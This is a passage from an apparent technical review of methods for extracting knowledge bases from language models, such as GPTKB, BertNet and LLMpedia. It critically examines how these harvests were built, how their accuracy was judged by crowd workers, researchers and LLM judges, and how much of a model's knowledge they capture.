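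Hu and colleagues merged duplicate entries only for people, and only when two entries had the same birth date, similar names and at least 30 percent of their triples in common. Other duplicates stayed, so the river Elbe has five entries under slightly different names, three giving its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. Such duplicates are a nuisance in a reference work, but they show how consistently the model answers. Merging them into one entry with both lengths would hide how often the model gave each.

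### The three large harvests

| Version | Model | Triples | Entities | API cost | Time | Where the run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 27 hours | 10 layers |
| v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 18 days | 10 layers |
| 2.0 | GPT-5.1, with GPT-5-mini | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 70 days | after questions about roughly 1 million entities |

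Hu and colleagues switched to a stronger model because the first extraction disappointed them. Some of its entities had more than 100,000 triples, almost all of them invented. The switch helped, and *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) reports 75 percent accuracy for v1.5.

The first two totals are nearly equal, but this doesn't show that the two models contain the same amount of knowledge. GPT-4o-mini gave about 35 triples per entity, and GPT-4.1 gave about 16 for twice as many entities. Hu and colleagues also chose to end both runs after ten layers. In the first run they had asked about 5.8 million names by then, and half of those names produced an empty list.

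The size of 2.0 needs similar care. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, report 1.6 million entities and an average of 38.4 triples per entity. Multiplying these figures gives about 61 million triples, not 38.4 million. The average makes sense only for the million or so entities that they queried GPT-5.1 about. The other 600,000 seem to be names that appeared in answers but were never queried, so this extraction also ended well before it had exhausted what the model could produce. Hu and colleagues do not report a depth limit or other stopping rule.

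### Munich the city and Munich the film

The first two harvests identified each entity only by its name, so triples about the city of Munich and *Munich*, the 2005 Steven Spielberg film, would end up in the same entry. The program also asks about each name only once, so if the model answers with facts about the city, it is never asked about the film. Merging similar names afterwards can't fix this, because the city and the film already have the same name.

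GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity an identifier, a one-sentence description and a list of alternative names, and it separates entities while the harvest is still running. Suppose the city is already in the knowledge base, and GPT-5.1 says of the actor Mathieu Amalric that a notable work of his is *Munich*. The program then goes through these steps:

1. GPT-5-mini decides whether "Munich" is a named entity or a literal. It sees the whole triple, because some names are ambiguous in this respect too. "01099" is a postcode in Dresden and also the name of a band.
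2. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, finds the five existing entities with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini reads their descriptions and picks one, or answers that none of them fits or that it is unsure. The city's description calls it the capital of Bavaria, which cannot be an actor's notable work, so none fits.
3. GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity, in this case a historical drama film.
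4. GPT-5-mini compares this description with those of existing entities that have exactly the same name. This second check is for very common names such as "Faculty of Law", which belongs to 309 entities, far too many to fit among five candidates.
5. If there is still no match, the film gets its own identifier. When its turn comes, GPT-5.1 receives the description along with the name and lists facts about the film.

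The second check is worth including. In a smaller run without it, the program wrongly merged 5 of 100 new entities into existing ones. In 22 of another 100 cases, it chose an entity that had a duplicate elsewhere in the knowledge base.

The run took 70 days mainly because each decision depends on earlier ones. If one triple mentions "Munich, Germany" and another mentions "Munich" before the city has an entry, handling both at once would create two entries for the same city. The program therefore processes mentions of a name one at a time, and handles them in parallel only after it has processed that name more than 50 times.

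Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases of each kind of decision by hand. When the program merged two mentions with the same name, it was right 98 times. When the names differed, it was right 91 times. All 100 pairs of entities that it kept apart despite a shared name were different things. For 95 of 100 entities, there was no duplicate under another name among the 20 entities with the most similar names, though this check would miss a duplicate with a very different name. The averages are 94.5 percent for merging and 97.5 percent for splitting, but they weight easy and hard cases equally, however often each occurs. Accuracy was somewhat lower for relations, at 89 percent for merging and 91 percent for splitting, and for classes, at 87 and 94 percent.

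Even with some errors, this is much better than identifying entities by name alone. The Eurozone has 21 members. A version that used only names listed 365, while GPTKB 2.0 lists 30. The excess comes partly from confusion between countries and their governments.

The remaining errors can attribute claims to a model that it never made. GPT-5.1 produced the claim that Eleonora Gonzaga influenced Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a sixteenth-century duke of Urbino. This is plausible, because she was his mother. But GPT-5-mini matched her name to another Eleonora Gonzaga, who became Holy Roman Empress in 1622. The knowledge base now records that a woman from the following century influenced the duke, and a reader would mistake this for a false belief of GPT-5.1.

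Readers can at least trace such mistakes on the website presented in *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), which shows the candidates and the prompt behind each match. For example, the site shows that "The Big Apple" became an alternative name for New York City after GPT-5.1 contrasted it with the Emerald City.

### GPTKB Studio

These harvests cost thousands of dollars, and each covers one model. GPTKB Studio, which Giordano and colleagues released in November 2026, lets users run the same process from a web browser. The user chooses a model, a topic, a seed entity and a language, and sets limits on cost, running time, depth and number of entities. The model should return no facts for subjects outside the topic, which keeps the harvest small. The user can also set the number of facts to request per entity with a slider, edit the prompt, and assign different models to listing facts,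 sorting tails and matching entities.

The largest run so far covered Germany. It started from Berlin and used Google's Gemma 4 26B for all three tasks. It ended by itself after 6.3 days, with 29,423 entities and 223,237 triples. Most runs on a limited topic end, as *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) found with an earlier version of the method.

Matching was less reliable than in GPTKB 2.0. One of the researchers checked 61 merges, without seeing which model or settings had produced them, and judged 78 percent correct, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The models were different from those in GPTKB 2.0, and a narrow topic probably makes matching harder because it contains so many related names. In a harvest about ancient Babylon, the program merged "Sonnengott", German for "sun god", with Shamash, a specific sun god. A more cautious setting raised the accuracy of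 merges from 73 to 87 percent, but left 1,104 entities in the Babylon harvest instead of 662. Counting entities to measure how much a model knows about Babylon can therefore give very different results for the same model, depending on the setting.

### What the procedure adds to the model's answers

The numbers of facts suggested in the prompt clearly influenced how many triples the model returned for the first GPTKB. About 860,000 entities have 10 triples, 66,000 have 50, and most of the rest are close to one of these values. Both numbers are in the prompt, and it is hard to see why a model's knowledge would otherwise cluster around them. For GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues changed the upper suggestion to "between 25 to 50 or more", still only for very popular subjects. GPT-5.1 then gave a median of 47 triples for 100 randomly sampled entities, few of which can have been very popular. The number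 of triples for an entity is therefore poor evidence of how much the model knows about it.

Models also return very different numbers of triples for the same prompt. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in that comparison, gave a median of 8. When Giordano and colleagues ran eight models on the Babylon topic in GPTKB Studio, the average ranged from 10 triples per entity for Llama-3.3-70B to 106 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Some of this variation may reflect differences in knowledge, but some surely reflects a tendency to write longer or shorter lists.

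The model's output also determines which facts enter the knowledge base. BertNet extracts triples for a relation that the researcher has picked, whereas GPTKB has the model generate the relations too. GPT-5.1 may therefore omit the river Isar from its list of facts about Munich and still name it correctly when asked which river runs through the city.

Each triple in GPTKB also has less evidence behind it than triples from earlier methods. BertNet averages a pair's score over at least ten wordings, and LMCRAWL requires two wordings to agree. GPTKB accepts whatever the model writes in response to one prompt and stores no probability with it. Hu and colleagues gave up these checks to reach millions of entities, which is reasonable for exploring a model but makes the triples weak evidence of what it consistently states.

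Several models produced GPTKB 2.0. Hu and colleagues call it an epistemic twin of GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 did write the triples. But about 44 million of the 47.7 million API calls used GPT-5-mini to sort tails and match entities, and the results determined what GPT-5.1 was asked about next. In a test on 100 tails, GPT-5-mini recognized 93 percent of the named entities and misclassified the rest as literals, which the program does not follow up. Its instructions also limit it to English names in Latin script, so the program presumably does not follow up names in Arabic or Chinese script either. The embedding model also affected the result, because GPT-5-mini can match a name only to candidates that the embedding model has retrieved.

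GPT-5.1's earlier answers also influenced its later ones. It wrote a description of each entity from the triple in which the entity first appeared, and was given that description when it listed facts about the entity. If the first triple led to a wrong description, every later fact could be about the wrong thing. The wording of a single triple is fairly direct evidence about GPT-5.1, but the number of entities and the links between them depend on both the model and the extraction procedure.

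Researchers could separate these influences by questioning the same models again, but only while the models remain available. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-5-mini on December 11, 2026, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 in January 2027, and GPT-5.1 in April 2027. After that, outsiders will be unable to check the triples against the models that produced them. If triples came from a model with downloadable weights, such as Gemma 4, anyone with a copy can repeat the questions and also read the probabilities that commercial APIs withhold.

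## Checking whether the harvested triples are true

Checking whether a model's triples are true requires no further access to the model, unlike checking their fidelity. Nobody can check a hundred million triples, so every accuracy figure comes from a sample. The figure depends on who judged the sample and what evidence they had about as much as it depends on the model.

### Crowd workers and BertNet

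Hao and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Three workers labeled each triple true, false or unjudgeable. The researchers accepted a triple if at least two workers called it true and rejected it if at least two called it false. Their accuracy figure is the share of triples accepted.

Workers were told to use Google for specific people and places, and the recommended time was about 20 seconds per question. A general statement counted as true "as long as it makes sense". For example, (phone, at location, bag) was true, but (phone, at location, fridge) was false because phones aren't usually in fridges. This is a reasonable standard for common sense, but it depends heavily on each worker's judgment. Three people with 20 seconds each could easily disagree about whether care prevents harm, which is one of the harvested triples.

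They did often disagree. Hao and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27. This statistic compares the disagreement between judges, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if they had given the same mix of answers at random, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If workers answered "true" 70 percent of the time and "false" otherwise, two workers would agree on 58 percent of triples by chance, and an alpha of 0.27 would mean that they actually agreed on about 69 percent. Hao and colleagues call this fair agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, wanted at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

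The verdict on any single triple is therefore unreliable. Averages over thousands of triples are more reliable, because random mistakes by the workers would usually shrink the differences between methods rather than create them. Hao and colleagues compared four ways of prompting RoBERTa-large. They harvested 1,000 triples for each relation they had written themselves, and their detailed results list 14 of these relations.

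| Prompts | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 33% | 47% |
| One prompt written by a person | 60% | 27% |
| The best single rewritten prompt | 69% | 23% |
| Several weighted prompts (the full method) | 73% | 20% |

AutoPrompt, an earlier method, searches for the string of words that makes known examples most probable, even if people can't read the result. Hao and colleagues think it did badly because it had only a handful of seed pairs to learn from.

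The full method clearly beats a single human prompt, but its advantage over the best single prompt is much less certain. The average gain across the 14 relations is 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.3. Accuracy rose from 63 to 89 percent for "place for", but fell from 60 to 40 percent for "prevent" and from 61 to 44 percent for "can but not good at". Hao and colleagues' case for calling the triples beliefs depends on consistency across prompts, and the human ratings don't show that adding prompts reliably improves accuracy.

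Some pairs for the relation "can but not good at" are hard to judge as true or false. Hao and colleagues print one from DistilBERT, (apple tree, wood). Workers rejected only 21 percent of RoBERTa-large's triples for this relation, and they reached no majority either way on another 35 percent.

### Accuracy and the size of the harvest

The accuracy of a BertNet harvest depends on how far down the ranked list it goes. For the 20 ConceptNet relations, workers accepted 88.0 percent of triples in a harvest of about 6,700, 81.6 percent in one of about 24,300, and 55.0 percent in one of 230,000. These averages understate how fast accuracy falls, because the larger harvests include the good triples from the top of the list. If each harvest contains the smaller ones, about 79 percent of the triples added in the second harvest were accurate, and only about 52 percent of those added in the third.

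Accuracy also falls as other methods produce more triples. When Hao and colleagues gave BertNet's head entities to COMET, a model trained on ConceptNet to supply tail entities, COMET's accuracy fell from 92.0 percent at 6,700 triples to 66.6 percent at 230,000.

The largest harvest is 55 percent accurate and contains roughly 127,000 triples that workers would accept, while the smallest is 88 percent accurate and contains about 5,900. The smallest is better for building a clean database, but someone studying what RoBERTa associates with what might prefer the largest, despite its errors. Both percentages describe the same model, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the size of the harvest.

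### A language model as the judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Hu and colleagues used another language model for most of their evaluation of the first GPTKB. For each sampled triple, they searched the web for its head and tail and collected snippets from the top five pages. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B then decided whether the snippets supported the triple. It was supposed to rely on the snippets, not its own knowledge.

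Of 1,000 triples from GPT-4o-mini, 31 percent were rated true, 61 percent plausible, 1 percent implausible and 7 percent false. A plausible triple fits the evidence but is not stated in it. Summarizing these figures as "only 31 percent true" or "only 7 percent false" would be misleading, because the evidence did not settle most cases.

GPT-4o-mini also invented some of the entities. Hu and colleagues found series of fictional characters in which it had continued the numbering, with entries such as Officer K.I.T.T. XV and Officer K.I.T.T. XVI. Web searches confirmed that 74 percent of sampled entities exist.

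*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* applies the same procedure to GPTKB v1.5, the harvest from GPT-4.1. It samples 100 triples from each layer of the search, where a layer holds the entities at a given number of steps from Vannevar Bush. Llama judged 75 percent of the triples true, 5.5 percent plausible and 19.5 percent false. Hu and colleagues also had 100 triples checked by hand, and 75 percent were again judged true, but only 14 percent false. Some triples could not be judged because parts of them made no sense.

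The matching totals are reassuring, but the two checks might still accept different triples. A sample of 100 also has a margin of error of about 8.5 points.

Accuracy varied only moderately by domain. The rest of each row below consists of plausible triples, of which politics had none:

| Subject area | Judged false | Judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| Sports | 24.1% | 67.5% |
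| Science | 23.8% | 70.6% |
| Business | 23.0% | 68.9% |
| Organizations | 20.0% | 72.2% |
| Persons | 19.3% | 74.2% |
| Locations | 17.5% | 75.7% |

The audit attributes its business and sports results to the fact that information in these fields is often numerical and goes out of date, which is believable. It attributes the politics results to GPT-4.1 mirroring polarized political discourse and so making confident assertions that are often wrong. A small sample is a more likely explanation, because the politics figures are exactly what 8 true and 3 false triples out of 11 would give. The audit doesn't state how many political triples it judged, but if the number was 11 or a small multiple of it, chance alone could explain the lack of "plausible" verdicts.

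Accuracy did not fall noticeably with depth, although the share of entities listed in Wikidata did. The audit presents this as strong evidence that GPT-4.1's knowledge extends well into obscure subjects. However, with only 100 triples per layer, each layer's figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the sample rules out a collapse in accuracy but could miss a slow decline.

To see what kinds of errors there were, the researchers checked triples by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify:

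- 32 had a wrong tail, usually something related to the right answer. One triple names William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley did represent an Ohio district, but it was the 17th.
- 9 had a doubtful head entity, which was nonexistent, ambiguous or just obscure. John Stewart, a British Army officer who died in 1811, is one of these.
- 9 had a doubtful relation. For the television series *Connections*, the relation is "hasMethod" and the tail is "tt0078588", which is the series' number in the film database IMDb.

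The doubtful relations probably come from the consolidation step, which merges relation names that look similar. GPT-4.1 may have given the IMDb number under a sensible relation name. If the 50 triples are typical, such errors affect about 4 or 5 percent of the harvest, and they lower GPT-4.1's measured accuracy even though GPT-4.1 probably did not make them. The triples with obscure head entities are a different problem, because some of them may be true.

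### GPTKB 2.0 and the entity descriptions

For GPTKB 2.0, the harvest from GPT-5.1, Hu and colleagues report much higher accuracy. A person checked 200 random triples against the web and judged 94.5 percent true, 2.5 percent plausible, 1.0 percent implausible and 2.0 percent false. The usual margin of error for a sampled share is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.945\times 0.055}{200}}\approx 0.032$$

or about 3 points either way.

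This margin of error reflects only the random choice of triples. The judge was also one of the researchers, and a second researcher who went through 100 of the same triples judged 90 percent true. The two agreed on 90 of the 100, but two people who call 94.5 percent and 90 percent of triples true would agree on about 85 of 100 by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement is roughly 0.3, close to the 0.27 of BertNet's crowd workers. Such measures can be low despite high agreement when nearly every triple is true, so the 0.3 is not alarming, and BertNet's figure is a little less bad than it looks. But the difference of 4.5 points between two careful judges is larger than the margin of error.

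An automatic judge gave a similar result on 1,000 triples, rating 92.8 percent true and 0.5 percent false. This judge was an agent, a language model that writes its own search queries before it decides.

Both the human and the automatic judge could see a one-sentence description of the head entity. When Hu and colleagues withheld it from the automatic judge, the share of triples judged true fell to 80.0 percent and the share judged false rose to 7.7 percent. Withholding the description seems to affect human judgments too. In an earlier test, Hu and colleagues judged a separate sample of 200 GPT-5.1 triples by hand without descriptions and found 83.5 percent true.

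Showing the description helps a judge check the right entity. Without it, a judge checking a fact about the city of *Munich* may search for the film instead, or vice versa. Hu and colleagues conclude that descriptions make triples much easier to interpret.

But GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions as well as the triples, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the judge. In one of their examples, the triple correctly places Calusa Beach in Monroe County, Florida, and the description mentions that the beach is in the Florida Keys. If GPT-5.1 had put the beach in the wrong place, the description might well have contained the same mistake, and a judge that didn't check carefully could have taken it as confirmation. The experiment can't separate this effect from the legitimate benefit of showing the judge which entity is meant. A description written by someone else, or one that gave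 only enough to identify the entity, would have been a better test.

### Why 75 and 94.5 percent are hard to compare

Measured accuracy was almost 20 points higher for GPT-5.1 than for GPT-4.1, but most of the difference may come from how the researchers measured it. Hu and colleagues also had three other language models judge triples from GPTKB 2.0 in what they call the bare task, apparently without the descriptions. One of them, Llama-4-Scout, used fixed search queries, much like the judge of v1.5.

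| Harvest | Judge | Description shown | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.5 | Llama-3.1-70B, fixed queries | No | 75.5% | 5.0% | 19.5% |
| 2.0 | Llama-4-Scout, fixed queries | Apparently not | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.7, own queries | Apparently not | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, own queries | Apparently not | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| 2.0 | Automatic judge, own queries | Yes | 92.8% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
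| 2.0 | Human | Yes | 94.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The first two rows differ by about 4 points. They come closest to a fair comparison, though the two Llama models may judge differently.

The share of false triples varies even more between judges. For GPTKB 2.0, it is 19.9 percent according to Llama-4-Scout and under 2 percent according to Opus and Gemini. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the queries, since a judge that can search again is more likely to find relevant pages. Llama-4-Scout also never used the label "plausible", so it may have labeled every triple it couldn't confirm as false. This casts some doubt on the 19.5 percent for v1.5, where the human check also found fewer false triples.

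The harvests also cover different entities. Wikidata lists 43 percent of the entities in v1.5 and 63 percent of those in the smaller GPTKB 2.0, so the entities in GPTKB 2.0 are probably better known on average. Which entities a harvest covers can affect its accuracy a good deal. In the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues found that 38 percent of triples were true in the first five layers of the harvest, but 31 percent were true across all ten.

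Finally, GPTKB 2.0 distinguishes entities that share a name and specifies which one GPT-5.1 should list facts about. This should prevent some errors whichever model is used. GPT-5.1 may well be more accurate than GPT-4.1, but measuring the difference would require running both on the same entities, with the same procedure and judge.

### Claims that the evidence does not settle

Calling a triple "plausible" leaves open how a judge should treat it when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. This question matters more as harvests reach more obscure subjects, and *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) deals with it most directly. GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, following the links from one article to the next much as GPTKB does. Another model then split sampled articles into short claims, up to ten per article, each stating a single fact about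 the subject. Such a claim is close to a triple in content, though it comes from running text.

The judge, GPT-4.1-nano, compared each claim with the Wikipedia article on the same subject and labeled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. Under a strict rule, it could never label a claim refuted just because Wikipedia didn't mention the fact. For example, if the claim is that a school opened in 1920 and Wikipedia gives 1850, the claim is refuted. If Wikipedia mentions only that the school is in Paris, the claim is unverifiable.

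Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 articles at random, and the subjects of 567 had a Wikipedia page. Of the claims about these subjects, 68.4 percent were supported, 1.2 percent were refuted and 30.5 percent were unverifiable. Because the unverifiable claims could be true or false, the share of claims that are true could be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent, even if the judge made no mistakes and Wikipedia contained no errors.

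Saeed and Razniewski favor the optimistic end of this range. As the search moved from one step to six steps from the starting article, the supported share of triples fell from 94 to 56 percent and the unverifiable share rose from 4 to 43 percent, while the refuted share never went above 2 percent. They conclude that GPT-5-mini is not making more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the evaluation can't verify some of the model's correct claims about them.

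The data don't support that conclusion, because the refuted share would stay low whether the unverifiable claims were true or invented. Wikipedia seldom contradicts an invented detail about an obscure subject. If GPT-5-mini makes up a minor prize for a little-known chemist, no article will mention that the chemist didn't win it. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a shorter paper about the project's website, more carefully calls these claims "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination".

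Other sources can sometimes verify claims that Wikipedia can't. For GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and had no evidence on the other six. When the judge used a selection of other reputable websites instead, it found support for five of those six. But this example is not typical. When Saeed and Razniewski judged the random sample against those websites, 42.8 percent of claims were unverifiable, more than with Wikipedia, although the websites covered more subjects.

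The choice of evidence may also explain why accuracy fell with depth here but held steady in GPTKB v1.5. Saeed and Razniewski searched only for the subject's name, so that the article being judged could not influence the evidence. The search for v1.5 used both the head and the tail of the triple, which makes it more likely to find a page that mentions the two together. This is a better way to find support for a true but obscure fact, but it may also lead a judge who doesn't check how the two are related to accept a false one. For example, a page can mention McKinley and an Ohio district without saying that he represented it.

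A human annotator reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 88 percent of the "supported" ones, 82 percent of the "refuted" ones and 94 percent of the "unverifiable" ones. These figures are slightly inconsistent with the others in the paper. If the annotator agreed with 82 percent of the 33 "refuted" verdicts, they considered at least 27 claims refuted, but Saeed and Razniewski report a total of 24. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall finding that few claims are contradicted outright and many can't be verified.

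Both this project and the v1.5 audit contrast their results with scores of about 90 percent on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for language models. The gap is real but not very surprising, because on MMLU the model picks the correct answer from four options on a subject taught in schools and universities, while in a harvest it states facts about whatever topics come up.

### What a filter for truth would remove

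Many of the triples are doubtful, but deleting every one that fails the check would also remove errors that the model really makes. The remaining triples would be more accurate, but they would not necessarily represent the model more faithfully.

Hu and colleagues' website lets visitors compare what different models list about the same entity. For the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a GPT model and a Llama model both gave a wrong date of birth. An editor would remove both triples, but someone studying the models would want to know whether the two dates match, since a shared error could point to a common source in the training data. The website marks triples as correct or incorrect without removing them, so it is useful for both purposes.

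A filter would also remove many claims that are not false. Keeping only the supported claims from GPT-5-mini's articles would discard about 32 percent of all the claims, but the evidence contradicts only one in 26 of those discarded. The remaining claims would be the ones that overlap with Wikipedia, so they would look extremely accurate but reveal little that Wikipedia doesn't already contain. A classifier trained to recognize true triples has a similar drawback.

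Hu and colleagues also suggest asking the model how confident it is in each triple and dropping those below some threshold. This would suit an interpreter better, provided that the stated confidence reflects the model's actual confidence. It could remove guesses while keeping firmly held falsehoods, which are the kind an auditor most needs to find.

Even then, somebody would have to work out where each remaining error came from. The triple about McKinley may be GPT-4.1's own mistake, in which case it belongs in a description of the model. The triple that calls an IMDb number a "method" is probably an accident of merging relation names, so it should be left out. Both are false when compared with the web, so an accuracy check can't show which one to keep.

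## How much of a model's knowledge a harvest misses

Researchers can estimate a harvest's accuracy by checking a sample of its triples, but its coverage depends on the triples it missed, which nobody can sample. Researchers have no list of everything the model could state, so they have used substitutes such as facts from existing databases, the same question asked in many wordings, and repeated harvests from the same model. The results are useful, but most measure something narrower than coverage.

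### Recall on a ready-made list

To measure what they call BertNet's coverage, Hao and colleagues took true triples from ConceptNet and the LAMA probe and made an equal number of false ones by randomly replacing an entity or the relation. They then ranked all the triples by BertNet's consistency score. At any cutoff, precision is the share of triples above the cutoff that are true, and recall is the share of all the true triples that are above it. With 100 true and 100 false triples, a cutoff that lets through 90 true and 30 false ones has a precision of 75 percent and a recall of 90 percent. A precision-recall curve plots the two for every cutoff.

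Scoring with several prompts gave the best curve on both sources, followed by the best single prompt and then the human-written prompt. It also beat COMET on the ConceptNet triples, and it beat LPAQA, an earlier method that combines many prompts, on the LAMA triples. This is good evidence that the score separates true triples from false ones.

The test is a poor measure of coverage because it leaves out BertNet's search. The program receives both entities and only has to score them. A recall of 90 percent would mean that 90 percent of ConceptNet's triples score above some cutoff. The search can still miss a high-scoring pair if either entity is longer than two tokens or has already appeared ten times.

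The test is also much easier than a harvest. Half of the triples in the mixture are true, and a random replacement usually produces nonsense. RoBERTa's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion single-token pairs, nearly all of them wrong for any given relation. A cutoff that let through only 1 percent of false triples would do very well on the test but would admit about 25 million of them in a harvest. A harvest therefore needs a far stricter cutoff, at which recall may be much lower.

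### Novelty

Hao and colleagues also report novelty, the share of a harvest's entities that do not appear in ConceptNet. It was 64.4 percent for their smallest harvest of ConceptNet relations, 68.8 percent for the middle one and 87.0 percent for the largest. Accuracy fell as the harvests grew, so some of the added novelty probably comes from mistakes. The measure also counts entities rather than facts, so it includes odd phrases that ConceptNet doesn't list and misses new, true connections between entities already listed there.

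For the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues looked up 2,000 random subjects in Wikidata. They found an exact match for 24 percent and a similar name for another 6.5 percent, and they describe the remaining 69.5 percent as apparently novel. In a separate sample, 63 percent of entities were not in Wikidata, and 17 percent could not be confirmed to exist through web searches. If nearly all the unconfirmed entities are also missing from Wikidata, which seems likely, about a quarter of the "novel" entities may be invented. Individual facts that are missing from Wikidata can also be wrong. More than 10 of the 41 triples about Vannevar Bush are not in Wikidata, and one of these gives the wrong number of children.

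Novelty shows that a test built from ConceptNet or Wikidata would have missed much of what these models produce. It can't show how much the harvest missed, because a harvest could consist entirely of new facts and still contain only a hundredth of what the model could state. Calculating the share of Wikidata's entities that the harvest contains doesn't help much either. If about 30 percent of GPTKB's 2.9 million entities are in Wikidata, they make up less than 1 percent of Wikidata's 113 million. But GPT-4o-mini surely never learned about most of those 113 million, many of which are scholarly articles, so this percentage doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge GPTKB captured.

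### One wording and many

Another approach is to ask for a fixed list of facts in many different ways. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) did this in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* with an extended version of the LAMA probe. They wrote five templates for each of 41 relations and had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, which gave 4,100 templates. They then compared the average score over all templates, the score with the best template for each relation, and the share of facts the model got right with at least one template.

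| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Average template | Best template per relation | Any template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (whole-word masking) | 0 | 13.6% | 45.0% | 66.4% |
| Phi3-small | 0 | 42.6% | 68.3% | 86.4% |
| Phi3-small | 4 | 66.1% | 71.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 34.3% | 71.0% | 87.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 4 | 72.7% | 77.3% | 86.3% |

These models are small and old by now, but the gaps are very large. An average template retrieved a third of the facts from Llama3-8B, and using the best template for each relation retrieved 71 percent. Prompt examples that used the same template as the question more than doubled the average but barely changed the last column. The examples seem to have made facts easier to retrieve without adding many new ones.

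Three years earlier, *How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) reported a similar result. BERT-large's score on the Wikidata part of LAMA rose from 32.5 to 44.8 percent when each question followed ten examples chosen for their similarity to its subject. Given "Rodmarton is a", BERT's first guess was "farmer". When the sentence "Nantmor is a village" came first, BERT correctly answered "village", with a probability of 75.5 percent. The example contains the answer, so BERT may partly have copied it. But with an airport as the example, "village" still came second, after "town".

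Because of gaps like these, researchers treat any single-prompt result as a lower bound. But the any-template score overstates the true total because it counts lucky guesses. A model that picked one of the seven continents at random each time would almost certainly name the right one at least once in 100 tries, so it would score nearly 100 percent without knowing anything. Lucky guesses probably account for a good deal of BERT's jump from 13.6 to 66.4 percent.

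### Repeating the harvest

Even when the wording of a prompt stays the same, a model can give different facts from one answer to the next. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for everything about Vannevar Bush 100 times. Of the 100 answers, 52 had about 21 triples each and 79 different triples between them, so a typical answer in this group had about a quarter of the group's triples. Some of the 79 are rewordings of each other. Another 32 answers had about 38 triples each. The GPTKB harvests rely on one answer per entity.

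In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski repeated whole harvests, which was feasible because they kept to three small topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. They harvested each topic ten times from GPT-4.1-mini with the same English prompt, the same starting entity and a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable one.

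All 30 runs ended within about three hours, when no entities were left in the queue. The Babylon runs went about 20 layers deep, the sitcom runs 11 and the DAX runs 8. Giordano and Razniewski therefore suggest that an open-ended harvest should finish a topic within about 20 layers of first reaching it. By this rule, the first two GPTKB harvests, which stopped after ten layers, did not finish any topic as deep as Babylon, even one they reached in the first step. Hu and colleagues also expect GPTKB 2.0 to be missing many obscure entities and facts.

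Some other runs on Babylon were still going after 96 hours. With prompts in Italian, German and French, GPT-4.1-mini kept producing entities, many of them longer names for things it had already listed. The Italian run, for example, went from "the government of Elam" to "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period". The runs in the other seven languages ended. Among other models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B finished in about an hour. The researchers stopped Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 after 96 hours, by which time they had produced 2.5 million and 1.2 million triples, most of them made up. The German model Teuken 7B kept breaking the required format and at one point extended a king's name into "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu".

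These outcomes do not seem to be fixed for a given model or language. In their evaluation of GPTKB Studio, Giordano and colleagues ran Babylon in German and Italian with Llama 3.3, and both runs finished. But gpt-oss-120b reached a six-hour limit with 7,129 entities, although an earlier run with the same name-based method had finished with 960.

Nor does a run that ends by itself contain everything. The ten Babylon runs were similar in size, averaging 1,670 entities with a standard deviation of 202, but they contained quite different entities. Giordano and Razniewski measured this with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of different items in the two sets together:

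$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

In Giordano and Razniewski's example, one run finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. The runs share one of four distinct names, so their similarity is 0.25. The actual average similarities were 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the sitcom and 0.51 for the DAX. Giordano and Razniewski take the first figure to mean that only about a third of a run's items turn up in another run. This is too pessimistic, because two runs of equal size with a similarity of one third have half of their entities in common.

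They also varied one condition at a time for Babylon. The last column of this table gives the share of entities for which an embedding model found a near match in meaning in another run.

| What varied | Runs that ended | Average entities | Jaccard similarity | Near matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Starting entity | 10 of 10 | 1,683 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Temperature (1 instead of 0) | 10 of 10 | 1,706 | 0.32 | 57% |
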